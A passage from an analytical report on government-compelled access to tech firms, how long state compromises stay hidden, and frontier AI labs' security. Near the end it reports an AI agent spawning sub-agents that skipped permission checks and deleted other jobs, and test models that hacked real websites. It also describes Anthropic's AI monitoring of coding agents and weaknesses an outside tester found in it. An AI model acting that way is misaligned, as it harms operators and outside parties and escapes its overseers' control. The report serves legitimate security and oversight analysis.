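After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had authorised the NSA to collect some communications without court orders, and The New York Times had revealed part of this programme a month before Klein came forward. The legality of AT&T's cooperation was therefore open to dispute, but no court ruled on it. In 2008 Congress gave phone companies retroactive immunity, which ended the suit against AT&T. The suit against the government failed because the courts accepted that the necessary evidence was a state secret, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

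### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added by the same 2008 law that protected AT&T, gave this kind of collection a firmer legal basis. It lets agencies use companies in the United States to target foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules on whom the agencies may target and how they may store and search what they collect. A special court that sits in secret reviews the rules and can approve the programme for up to a year. The government then sends directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must help. It does not need a separate court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.

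A company can contest a directive before the same court. Yahoo fought one under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008, but the public did not learn which company had brought the case until 2013. Companies that defy a valid directive face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on the programme.

At least one company has persuaded the courts that it was not the kind of provider the law covered. The surveillance court ruled for the unnamed company in 2022, in an opinion that the government released with heavy redactions (FISC 2023), and the appeals court agreed. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the rulings appear to have excluded firms that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores other people's messages. The New York Times reported that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing.

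Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include other service providers with access to such equipment. The Senate intelligence committee said in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that the government would use the change "exclusively" for the type of company in the court case, and that very few companies were involved. The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of those companies and a report every six months.

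Critics focus instead on the law's wording. In a letter with about two dozen other groups, the Brennan Center (2024) argued that almost any American business has phones, computers or routers that fit the definition. A firm that could not separate out one target's messages might have to give NSA staff direct access to its equipment. The groups said the drafters had chosen such broad language to hide the reference to data centres, and that one administration's promise would not bind the next. They are right about the text. The government may well be right about how it has used the power, but outsiders can't check because the list is secret.

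Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but collection continued because existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

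Some lawmakers worried that companies would stop cooperating sooner. The Press Herald reported that two providers had told the government in April 2024 that they would stop if the law lapsed. But Congress has said explicitly that the duty to comply and the protection from lawsuits continue with the old directives, so a company that refused would probably lose in court. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed this unless the law required a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

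### Orders with a gag

A company that receives a surveillance directive is usually not allowed to tell its customers. The same applies to many national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand certain customer records without first going to a judge. Companies can ask a court to lift the ban on disclosure, and they can publish the number of orders they receive only in broad ranges.

In the summer of 2013, the FBI sought information about one of the about 400,000 users of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. The user was Edward Snowden, as the government accidentally confirmed in 2016 by leaving his email address in a published court file. A court first ordered Lavabit to record whom Snowden was in contact with. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the court ordered him to hand over the private keys that protected every customer's connections.

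Levison offered to collect the data on the one account himself, but prosecutors turned him down. He then delivered the keys on 11 pages, in print so small it was barely legible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did after two days. On 8 August he closed the service and said publicly that he could not explain why. The court unsealed much of the record that October. The next year an appeals court upheld the penalty because Levison had raised his main objections too late. It did not decide whether the government may demand a key that decrypts every user's traffic in order to watch one person.

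Yahoo's case is less certain, because it depends on anonymous sources. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for something American intelligence had specified. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted the filters it already used to catch spam and child abuse images, and that a secret court order had required it to look for a digital "signature" tied to a state-sponsored terrorist group. By this account the search had a narrow target but still examined everyone's mail. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which does not rule out that it existed in 2015.

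According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team found the program within weeks of its installation and thought hackers had broken in. Managers had not told the team about it. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned after learning that the chief executive had approved the program, and reportedly told colleagues that a flaw in it could have let hackers read the stored emails. If this is accurate, the order's secrecy excluded the people who were best able to make the program secure.

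### Britain's notice to Apple

British law lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires the company to keep or build the ability to help with surveillance. Reading a particular message still requires a separate warrant. The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. The setting keeps the encryption keys only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't open the data even if a court orders it to.

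The Washington Post reported the notice in February 2025. Later that month Apple withdrew the setting from British users. It could not have confirmed that a notice was the reason, but it said it had never built "a backdoor or master key", The Record reported. A court filing indicated that the notice would give Apple the ability to reach the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

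Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change of circumstances", which would fit a new notice replacing the old one.

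Officials still would not say whether any notice existed. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator accepted this refusal in a decision on a freedom-of-information request (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Apple brought a second claim in July. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to give Congress further details. The tribunal quoted their letter in a judgment of 19 November (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

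That judgment ended nearly two years of official silence. The judges stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They found that confirming the notice would tell adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere, because "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The contents of the notice are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

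### Supervision and secrecy

Governments argue that this access differs from hacking because the law authorises it and judges supervise it. After the ruling, a British government spokesperson compared it to a judge's order to search a criminal's home or car, and said that the government "never has direct access to a company's communications systems or data". The spokesperson added that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide matters of public safety. American officials also stress that the access is useful, and McDaniel (2026), *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports their claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Nobody outside government can check that figure, and it measures how often analysts use the material, not whether they could have obtained it with individual orders.

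Critics object that customers can't challenge an order they never hear about, and that courts decide better when both sides know the facts. Privacy International and Liberty, two campaign groups, brought their own case about the Apple notice. A Privacy International lawyer complained that the groups had to "sustain the fiction that the order does not exist", according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. The tribunal excluded the groups from part of the September hearing, and excluded both the groups and Apple from another part. A lawyer it had appointed argued the groups' side in their absence but could not consult them about what was said.

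The record partly supports each side. The 2022 ruling against the American government shows that a secret court can enforce limits without public scrutiny, but Congress then changed the law without telling the public what the change was for. The British tribunal twice overruled the government on secrecy, but it relied heavily on leaks and on statements by American politicians, including President Trump. A notice to a smaller company without political support in Washington might still be secret.

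The few people inside a company who know about compelled access see it quite differently from a covert break-in. A compelled company has a document that states what it must do, and its lawyers can contest it. Belgacom had no order to read or contest when GCHQ entered its network. Outsiders see little of this difference. A company under a gag may refuse to comment, but so may a company that has received no order, so that its silence won't reveal one if it arrives later. The government also declines to confirm or deny either kind of operation.

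Technical evidence might not show whether access was authorised either, since Yahoo's security team examined the program itself and still mistook an authorised search for an intrusion. An outside researcher who found unexplained access at an AI lab would know less than that team did. The legal status of an arrangement can also change later, as AT&T's did when Congress granted immunity.

### What these laws could reach at an AI lab

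American police can already get a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Homeland Security agents served a warrant on OpenAI for one user's data, and the FBI used another warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are the contents of electronic communications under a 1986 law, so police need a warrant to get them. The reasoning is strong because courts have long treated a person's exchanges with a website this way. The OpenAI warrant also cited that law, though the agent may have copied standard wording. Courts have yet to work out how the law's definitions apply to AI companies, and it is also unsettled whether police may ask a lab for every user who typed a particular question.

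Pfefferkorn's argument would help the government in intelligence cases. Section 702 borrows two of its definitions of a provider from the 1986 law. If a lab counts as a provider under that law, it was probably subject to Section 702 directives even before Congress widened the definition in 2024, and the government could collect the conversations of foreigners abroad without a warrant. No court has said so in a published ruling. Courts look at each service separately, according to another ZwillGen analysis, so they might treat a chatbot differently from a product that runs on a customer's own machines.

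The 2024 change matters more for the companies that rent computers to labs. If it was really aimed at cloud data centres, the government could send a directive to the owner of the building or the machines. The owner would be barred from disclosing it, so the lab might never find out. How much the owner could hand over would depend on the lab's encryption. A lab that wants to know who can read its users' conversations therefore also has to consider the orders these companies could receive.

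Governments have also tried to make companies change their systems, and the law on this is much less settled. Lavabit's appeal did not resolve whether a company can be forced to hand over its master keys, and the tribunal has yet to rule on the notice to Apple. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the request when it found another way to unlock the phone. An order to search all prompts for certain words would resemble what Yahoo reportedly did, and many labs already scan conversations for misuse. An order to alter a model so that it treated some users differently would go well beyond any of these cases. A government might argue that a duty to provide "assistance" covers such an order, but no public decision supports that reading.

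Model weights fit these laws worst, because they are company property, whereas Section 702 and Britain's notices are meant to help agencies obtain communications. American intelligence rules have begun to deal with models, but mainly with those that agencies use themselves. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes guidance from November 2024 under which an agency that acquires a commercial model has not "collected" the model's training data. If the agency trains the model further on protected data, it must follow the usual rules on storing and searching that data. The guidance applies to agencies that already have a model and gives them no power to demand one.

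A home state would need a different legal power to obtain the weights. It might use a search warrant, if the weights were evidence of a crime, or emergency powers over industry, but lawyers could argue about either for years. It can also act quickly under laws written for other purposes. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used an export order to give Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model. But an export order controls who may use a model and does not give officials a copy of it.

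## How long the compromises lasted and how representative they are

The compromises stayed hidden for between two months and fifty years. Some of that variation comes from measuring different things, because an operation can end, be discovered by its victims and become public at different times.

### Three clocks

Three periods begin when an agency first gains access. The first ends when the access ends, the second when the firm or its customers discover the compromise, and the third when the public learns of it. The second period is the time the compromise goes undetected, which matters most to a defender. The third matters to anyone using published cases to estimate how often states succeed.

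At ANOM, all three periods ended almost together in June 2021, because the FBI and its partners shut the service down. The CIA gave up Crypto AG in 2018, two years before customers got proof of who had owned it. Twitter's managers learned of the compromise within about a year, and the public learned of it three years later. Salt Typhoon may reverse the usual order, since the public has known about it since 2024 and the hackers may still be inside some networks.

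| Route | Case | Access | Firm or customers found out | Public found out | Time undetected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned firm | Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | February 2020 | February 2020 | 50 years | Leaked agency histories |
| Owned firm | ANOM | 2018–2021 | June 2021 | June 2021 | About 3 years | Police choice |
| Weakened product | RSA | 2004–2013 | September 2013 | September 2013 | 9 years | Snowden documents |
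| Weakened product | Juniper | 2012–2015 | December 2015 | December 2015 | About 3 years | The firm's own review |
| Agency break-in | Vodafone Greece | 2004–2005 | March 2005 | 2006 | 7 months | Technical fault |
| Agency break-in | Belgacom | 2011–2013 | June 2013 | September 2013 | 2 years 5 months | Technical fault |
| Agency break-in | Gemalto | 2010–unknown | February 2015 | February 2015 | 5 years | Snowden documents |
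| Agency break-in | Salt Typhoon | 2021–unknown | 2024 | Autumn 2024 | About 3 years | Mostly FBI warnings |
| Police break-in | EncroChat | April–June 2020 | May 2020 | July 2020 | About 2 months | Technical fault |
| Police break-in | Sky ECC | 2019–2021 | March 2021 | March 2021 | About 2 years | Police choice |
| Police break-in | Exclu | 2022–2023 | February 2023 | February 2023 | 5 months | Police choice |
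| Police break-in | Matrix | 2024 | December 2024 | December 2024 | 3 months | Police choice |
| Staff | Twitter | 2014–2015 | Late 2015 | 2018 | 1 year | Warning from Western intelligence |
| Company cooperation | AT&T | 2003–unknown | 2006 | 2006 | 3 years | Retired technician |
| Secret order | Yahoo | 2015–unknown | October 2016 | October 2016 | About 1½ years | Anonymous sources |

Where managers knew of the compromise, as at Crypto AG, AT&T and Yahoo, the table counts time undetected until the customers found out. The RSA dates cover the period when Dual_EC_DRBG was the default, because nobody has publicly shown that the NSA used it to read messages. The table leaves out Hezbollah's pagers, which Israel built to explode, and cases that are hard to date, such as Omnisec and Ghost.

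Several entries depend on which events count as the start of a compromise and its discovery. Crypto AG's fifty years would shrink to six if Italy's and Egypt's discovery of a weak machine in 1976 counted, and RSA's nine would shrink to three if the Microsoft researchers' warning of 2007 did. Sky ECC's two years would shrink to about three weeks if the compromise were counted only from when investigators could read messages live. Some sources also give inconsistent dates. *Legal aspects of the EncroChat- and SkyECC operation* (Oerlemans, 2023) gives both 18 November and 18 December 2020 as the start of the main interception. *Operation Kraken* (2024), an explainer from the Australian Federal Police, correctly places the fall of EncroChat in 2020 and of Sky ECC in 2021, but puts both in 2018 in its closing timeline.

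Many of these operations came to light by luck. Vodafone Greece, Belgacom and EncroChat discovered theirs after someone investigated a malfunction. Edward Snowden alone supplied the documents behind two other entries and the best evidence of who hacked Belgacom. Twitter and most of Salt Typhoon's victims learned of their compromises from a government. Juniper is the only firm in the table that apparently found the intruder's work through its own checks, without a malfunction or a tip, although T-Mobile also did so within the Salt Typhoon campaign.

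### What fifteen cases can bear

| Route | Cases | Range of time undetected | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned firms | 2 | 3 to 50 years | 26 years |
| Weakened products | 2 | 3 to 9 years | 6 years |
| Break-ins by intelligence agencies | 4 | 7 months to 5 years | 2 years 8 months |
| Break-ins by police | 4 | 2 months to 2 years | 4 months |
| Staff, cooperation and secret orders | 3 | 1 to 3 years | 1½ years |
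| All | 15 | 2 months to 50 years | 2 years 5 months |

The 26-year median is the midpoint between only two cases, Crypto AG and ANOM, and is far from the duration of either. The police operations were short mostly because police chose when to end them, so their durations are a poor guide to how long the victims would have taken to notice.

Dropping Crypto AG moves the overall median by only a few months but cuts the average from more than five and a half years to about two and a half. Even if these fifteen cases were a random sample of all such operations, which they are far from being, a standard calculation would put the true median anywhere between seven months and three years, with about 96% confidence.

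### The operations missing from the list

An operation can enter the table only after somebody exposes it, so the longest-lived ones are missing. Statisticians call this right truncation. If twenty operations all began in 2010, and nine stayed hidden for three years and eleven for thirty, a list drawn up in 2026 could include only the nine. The median on that list would be three years, while the true median would be thirty. Checking the nine dates more carefully would not reveal the error.

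Crypto AG would itself have been missing from a list of proven operations made in January 2020, and the longest entry would have been RSA's nine years. Truncation can also create a false trend, because an operation that began in 2021 and will stay hidden for twenty years can't be in the table yet. The six operations in the table that began in 2018 or later all stayed hidden for about three years or less, but that doesn't necessarily mean victims have become better at noticing.

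Published cases overstate how often agencies succeed, because successes are more likely than failures to become public. Suppose agencies try to compromise 100 vendors and succeed at ten, and reporters learn of eight successes and two failures. The published record then shows an 80% success rate, although the true rate is 10%. If there are another 900 vendors that no agency targeted, agencies have compromised 1% of all vendors, but nobody could work that out from the published cases. Gretag, which refused for decades to cooperate, is one of the few failures on record.

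Compromises by the most capable agencies therefore probably last longer than the table indicates, but the impression that agencies nearly always succeed is almost certainly wrong.

### Counting the encrypted-phone firms

A fair estimate of how often states succeed in compromising firms requires a group that includes the firms that escaped. Sellers of encrypted phones are the closest available to such a group. From 2016 to 2024, police closed, infiltrated or ran at least ten encrypted phone services: Ennetcom, PGP Safe, IronChat, Phantom Secure, EncroChat, Sky ECC, ANOM, Exclu, Ghost and Matrix. *Crimephones Are a Cop's Best Friend* (Uren, 2023) lists seven of the eight that police had targeted in these ways by May 2023. The eighth, IronChat, appears in Security Management's Dutch article *Ruim miljard gekraakte berichten zijn goudmijn voor politie*.

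Police obtained users' messages from nine of the ten firms. The exception is Phantom Secure. According to Uren, the FBI closed it and prosecuted its chief executive without reading its traffic. Police probably did obtain messages from PGP Safe, although Uren groups it with Phantom Secure. Security Management counts PGP Safe among seven providers whose data Dutch police hold, and Computer Weekly's *Forensic Institute provides Hansken viewing method for Dutch lawyers* mentions a dataset of its communications.

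The firms that escaped are much harder to count. AFP names Ciphr, the most popular service in Australia in 2021, which stopped its resellers from serving Australians after ANOM was exposed. Uren names No. 1 BC, a favourite of the Calabrian mafia that was still in business in 2023, and jokes that police may already have compromised it. Including these two, police read the messages of nine services out of twelve, or 75%. The Daily Beast's *Meet Danny, the Guy Selling Encrypted Phones to Organized Crime* names six more sellers and refers to many others, some of which just rebranded another firm's phones. Adding the six lowers the share to half, and if there were thirty independent firms, it would be 30%. Leaving out ANOM, which the police ran themselves, hardly changes these figures.

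A typical customer faced a higher risk of compromise than a typical firm, because police got into the biggest services. Sky ECC, the largest of them according to AFP, had more than eight times as many users as Phantom Secure, which had about 20,000 at its peak.

Police had good reasons to choose these firms. They could argue to judges that most of the users were criminals, and an FBI agent said after the ANOM arrests that every device had been used for crime. Important servers were in countries willing to help. Canada, for instance, handed over an Ennetcom server on which the firm had left the keys to its users' messages. Police also had a motive to choose big services, which supply more data than small ones, because Dutch police researchers urge investigators to acquire large datasets for later analysis, according to Oerlemans. Each closure also helped the next operation. ANOM's popularity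 "soared" after Sky ECC closed, according to the Dutch police's *Police again succeed in large-scale interception of criminal messages*.

Police could end an operation for safety reasons. They revealed their monitoring of IronChat messages because users had begun to accuse one another of informing and might have turned violent, according to Police Professional's *Dutch police admit accessing criminal chats by intercepting encryption server*.

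Police did not need to stay hidden in Ennetcom's network. Computable (2016) reported that they took it offline on 19 April 2016 and copied its servers. They later decrypted millions of stored messages. A table of durations would list this compromise at close to zero, although it exposed years of users' secrets, and would list a quick theft of model weights the same way.

The rate of compromise among the phone firms is a poor base rate for AI labs. The labs have mostly ordinary customers and much larger security budgets, but they also attract stronger attackers.

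### How long people keep a secret

Since nobody can list the secrets that have held, some researchers have tried to model them. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how soon a secret comes out, in order to test claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, and one minus that number is the yearly rate of exposure. If exposures happen at random at this rate, the chance L that the secret is out after t years is:

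L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme, involved up to 30,000 people over six years. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, involved 6,700 people over 25 years. Unsound forensic work at the FBI involved 500 people over six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, which gave leak rates of about 4.1 per million people per year for PRISM, 4.2 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI.

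At the lowest rate, the chance that at least one of 20 people gives the secret away in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^20, or about 0.008%, and the chance of exposure within ten years is about 0.08%. For 1,000 people, the number of specialists in a top-priority state operation on RAND's scale, the chances are 0.41% in a given year and 4% within ten years. At the highest rate, the ten-year chances rise to 5% for 20 people and 89% for 1,000.

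The model's estimates of the risk of exposure range from 4% to 89%, which is too wide a range to show whether a large state operation would stay secret for a decade. At the lowest leak rate, the model also doesn't support Grimes's summary that secrets shared by 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", because the paper's results allow 1,257 people to keep a secret for ten years with a risk of exposure of no more than 5%. At the highest rate, the limit is 21 people.

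The paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as their members die, Grimes applied the rate at the end of the period to the whole period. This produced curves on which the chance that a secret had already come out rose and then fell, which is impossible. The commenter nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out on the journal's website three days after publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication by time with an integral, which adds up the rate as it changes. The error did not affect the formula for a group of constant size, which Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses again alongside the corrected general form.

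The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the calculus. Hagen (*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, 2022) objects that Grimes measured only secrets that came out, and that the three secrets have little in common. For example, doctors published the Tuskegee study in medical journals, while Snowden took enormous risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed the secrets had not taken part in them. Hagen finds this objection only partly fair, since all three people worked inside the institutions concerned.

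Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, criticises Grimes's head counts. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew. Grimes did this deliberately, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt by keeping the leak rate low. That is reasonable for testing a supposed plot by 411,000 NASA employees, but misleading for a secret kept by a small group. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Using only exposed secrets biases the rate in the opposite direction, upwards, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

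The Crypto AG operation lasted another four decades after the firm's former head of research talked to the Swiss police, which also contradicts the assumption in Grimes's model that a single leak ends a secret. Hagen argues more generally that a leak need not end a secret, because people can often dismiss it as a rumour. Grimes's model considers only exposure by insiders, whereas several of the break-ins came to light because equipment failed.

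The model's general direction is still plausible. Grimes concludes that secrets probably last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet. The owners of Crypto AG acted as if this were true, keeping the secret from most of the company's board.

### Ordinary intrusions and recent espionage

Companies that investigate break-ins see many more cases than the fifteen in the table. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, which Google owns. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had joined companies as staff or contractors.

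The overall figure is low partly because many criminals announce themselves. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock up a victim's data and demand money, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time. Across all types of attack, even ordinary companies first found the evidence themselves in only 52% of cases. They heard from an outside organisation in 34% and from the attacker in 14%.

Some recent espionage has lasted much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes hackers with suspected links to China who put malware on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover. The hackers targeted technology companies, software providers and law firms, among others, and went undetected for 393 days on average. A few very long intrusions may have raised that average, so it isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's median of 122 days.

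The median duration in the table of famous cases is about 880 days, roughly seven times Mandiant's figure of 122 days for espionage. Much of the gap probably comes from selection, since spy operations that last for years are more likely to become famous than those a company stops after a month. Better monitoring may explain some of it too, because most of the famous break-ins by intelligence agencies are more than ten years old. But Mandiant investigates only discovered intrusions at organisations that call it in, so 122 days is probably too low for the most skilled states.

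A reasonable starting guess is that a state's break-in at a frontier lab would last between four months and a little over a year, with a real chance of several years. In that time the intruders could read a great many conversations, and they would probably need far less time to copy the weights.

Such intrusions can last longer than many companies keep their logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that firms with the standard 90 days of logs can't tell how intruders like the BRICKSTORM group first got in, or how much they reached. A lab with logs that short might find an intruder and still not know whether its weights were stolen.

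## How well frontier labs are protected today

How long a state could stay inside a frontier lab, and what it could take, depends on the lab's defences. Outsiders know only part of these defences, from leaked ratings, the labs' own reports and publicly known incidents. The Financial Times reported the newest ratings on 4 December 2026. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, which is lower than the levels meant to stop state agencies.

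### The ratings and Anthropic's objection

The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, supported the ratings on the record, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen also explained why a lab might stay at that level. Better protection, she said, would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow work on new models, so a lab that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA,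 said the labs "could do a lot more" and that somebody should require them to.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but an outside reviewer could miss gaps as well as effective defences, so the true level might be lower or higher than the rating. Anthropic's own reports place it at roughly the same level as the leaked ratings do.

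### What Anthropic says about its own security

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a programme to protect its weights against most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded three groups:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example through a recruited insider or a new combination of flaws
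- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks using zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders"

The last term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, including ordinary engineers who work on those systems. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic falls short of SL3 on this point by its own description.

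Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covers events up to mid-July. It kept the same limits, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop the excluded attackers. The company has an interest in presenting the weakness as industry-wide, but the leaked rating of OpenAI is consistent with the claim.

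Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers who use them will become more capable. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation also make it harder to get at a model's abilities through the normal service, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

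The February report lists ten notable controls, and the August report lists the same ten:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down any transfer of terabytes and make it easier to notice |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to agree before anyone gets access to weights |
| Approved software | Lets employees' devices run only programs that the company has cleared |
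| Hardware login keys | Prevent a fake login page from capturing usable credentials |
| Approved devices | Let only devices that Anthropic manages log in to systems with weights |
| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud users log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in a less sensitive system from moving to a more sensitive one |
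| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity |
| Location checks | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even with valid credentials |

Outsiders cannot judge how well these controls work. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. It has good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but the redactions also hide them from everyone else. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

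Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is protecting a more valuable secret with the same level of security. The August report disclosed a model, called Model 2, that Anthropic plans to use only inside the company. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had offered to outsiders by then. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Banerjee thought a state would most want to steal this kind of unreleased model.

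### What Anthropic failed to notice

Anthropic's reports are unusually frank about mistakes, several of which lasted a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to keep its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the conversations of outside contractors who rate the models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people took part in the conversations. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

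In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company was not logging that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Vodafone Greece also discovered its intruders because of a malfunction, but it had kept the records that led engineers to the cause.

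In a third set of errors, Anthropic ran tests in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, the company noticed this only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

These incidents show that people at a leading lab can overlook unexpected activity on important systems for a long time. They are only indirect evidence of how quickly Anthropic's security team would detect spying by a state, because none of them involved a spy and the systems that monitor for misbehaving AI are separate from those that monitor for intruders. The security team uses its own tools and vendors' products to look for outside attackers and malicious employees on the company's servers and devices.

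Anthropic has been adding people and automation to its monitoring of AI agents. In February, for more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by the company's coding agent. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week, which other models filtered and summarised, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By August, about 50 cases a week reached a human, but the monitors still checked 0.2% or less of some internal traffic. A tester from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledged errors in the company's security processes and said that its standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

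### Other labs and an earlier warning

The other leading labs have mostly published security aims, which are hard to compare with a rating. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in 2025, recommends security roughly matching SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on which dangerous abilities a model has. A recommendation of SL4 does not mean the company has achieved it. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capabilities. In it, the company also promises to halt development of models with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

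In its 2025 framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, aimed to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state, which is close to the limit that Anthropic describes. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide what meets that standard.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US State Department, took a harsher view in April 2025. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, concluded that every American AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage. They had talked to people from the labs, the data-centre industry and intelligence, and visited a large data centre with former special-forces members who knew how states carry out such operations. They also worried that many data-centre components are made in China.

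The Harrises' Gladstone report is harder to check than RAND's because many of its sources were anonymous and the public version was partly redacted. Its conclusion is still compatible with the recent ratings, since it considered only state attackers. It went further in treating the buildings and the hardware supply as urgent weaknesses, which a lab that rents its computers cannot fix alone.

### A recorder in a meeting room

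The most serious public accusation of state espionage at a frontier lab concerns conversations rather than weights. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosts talks about research, product plans and dealings with governments.

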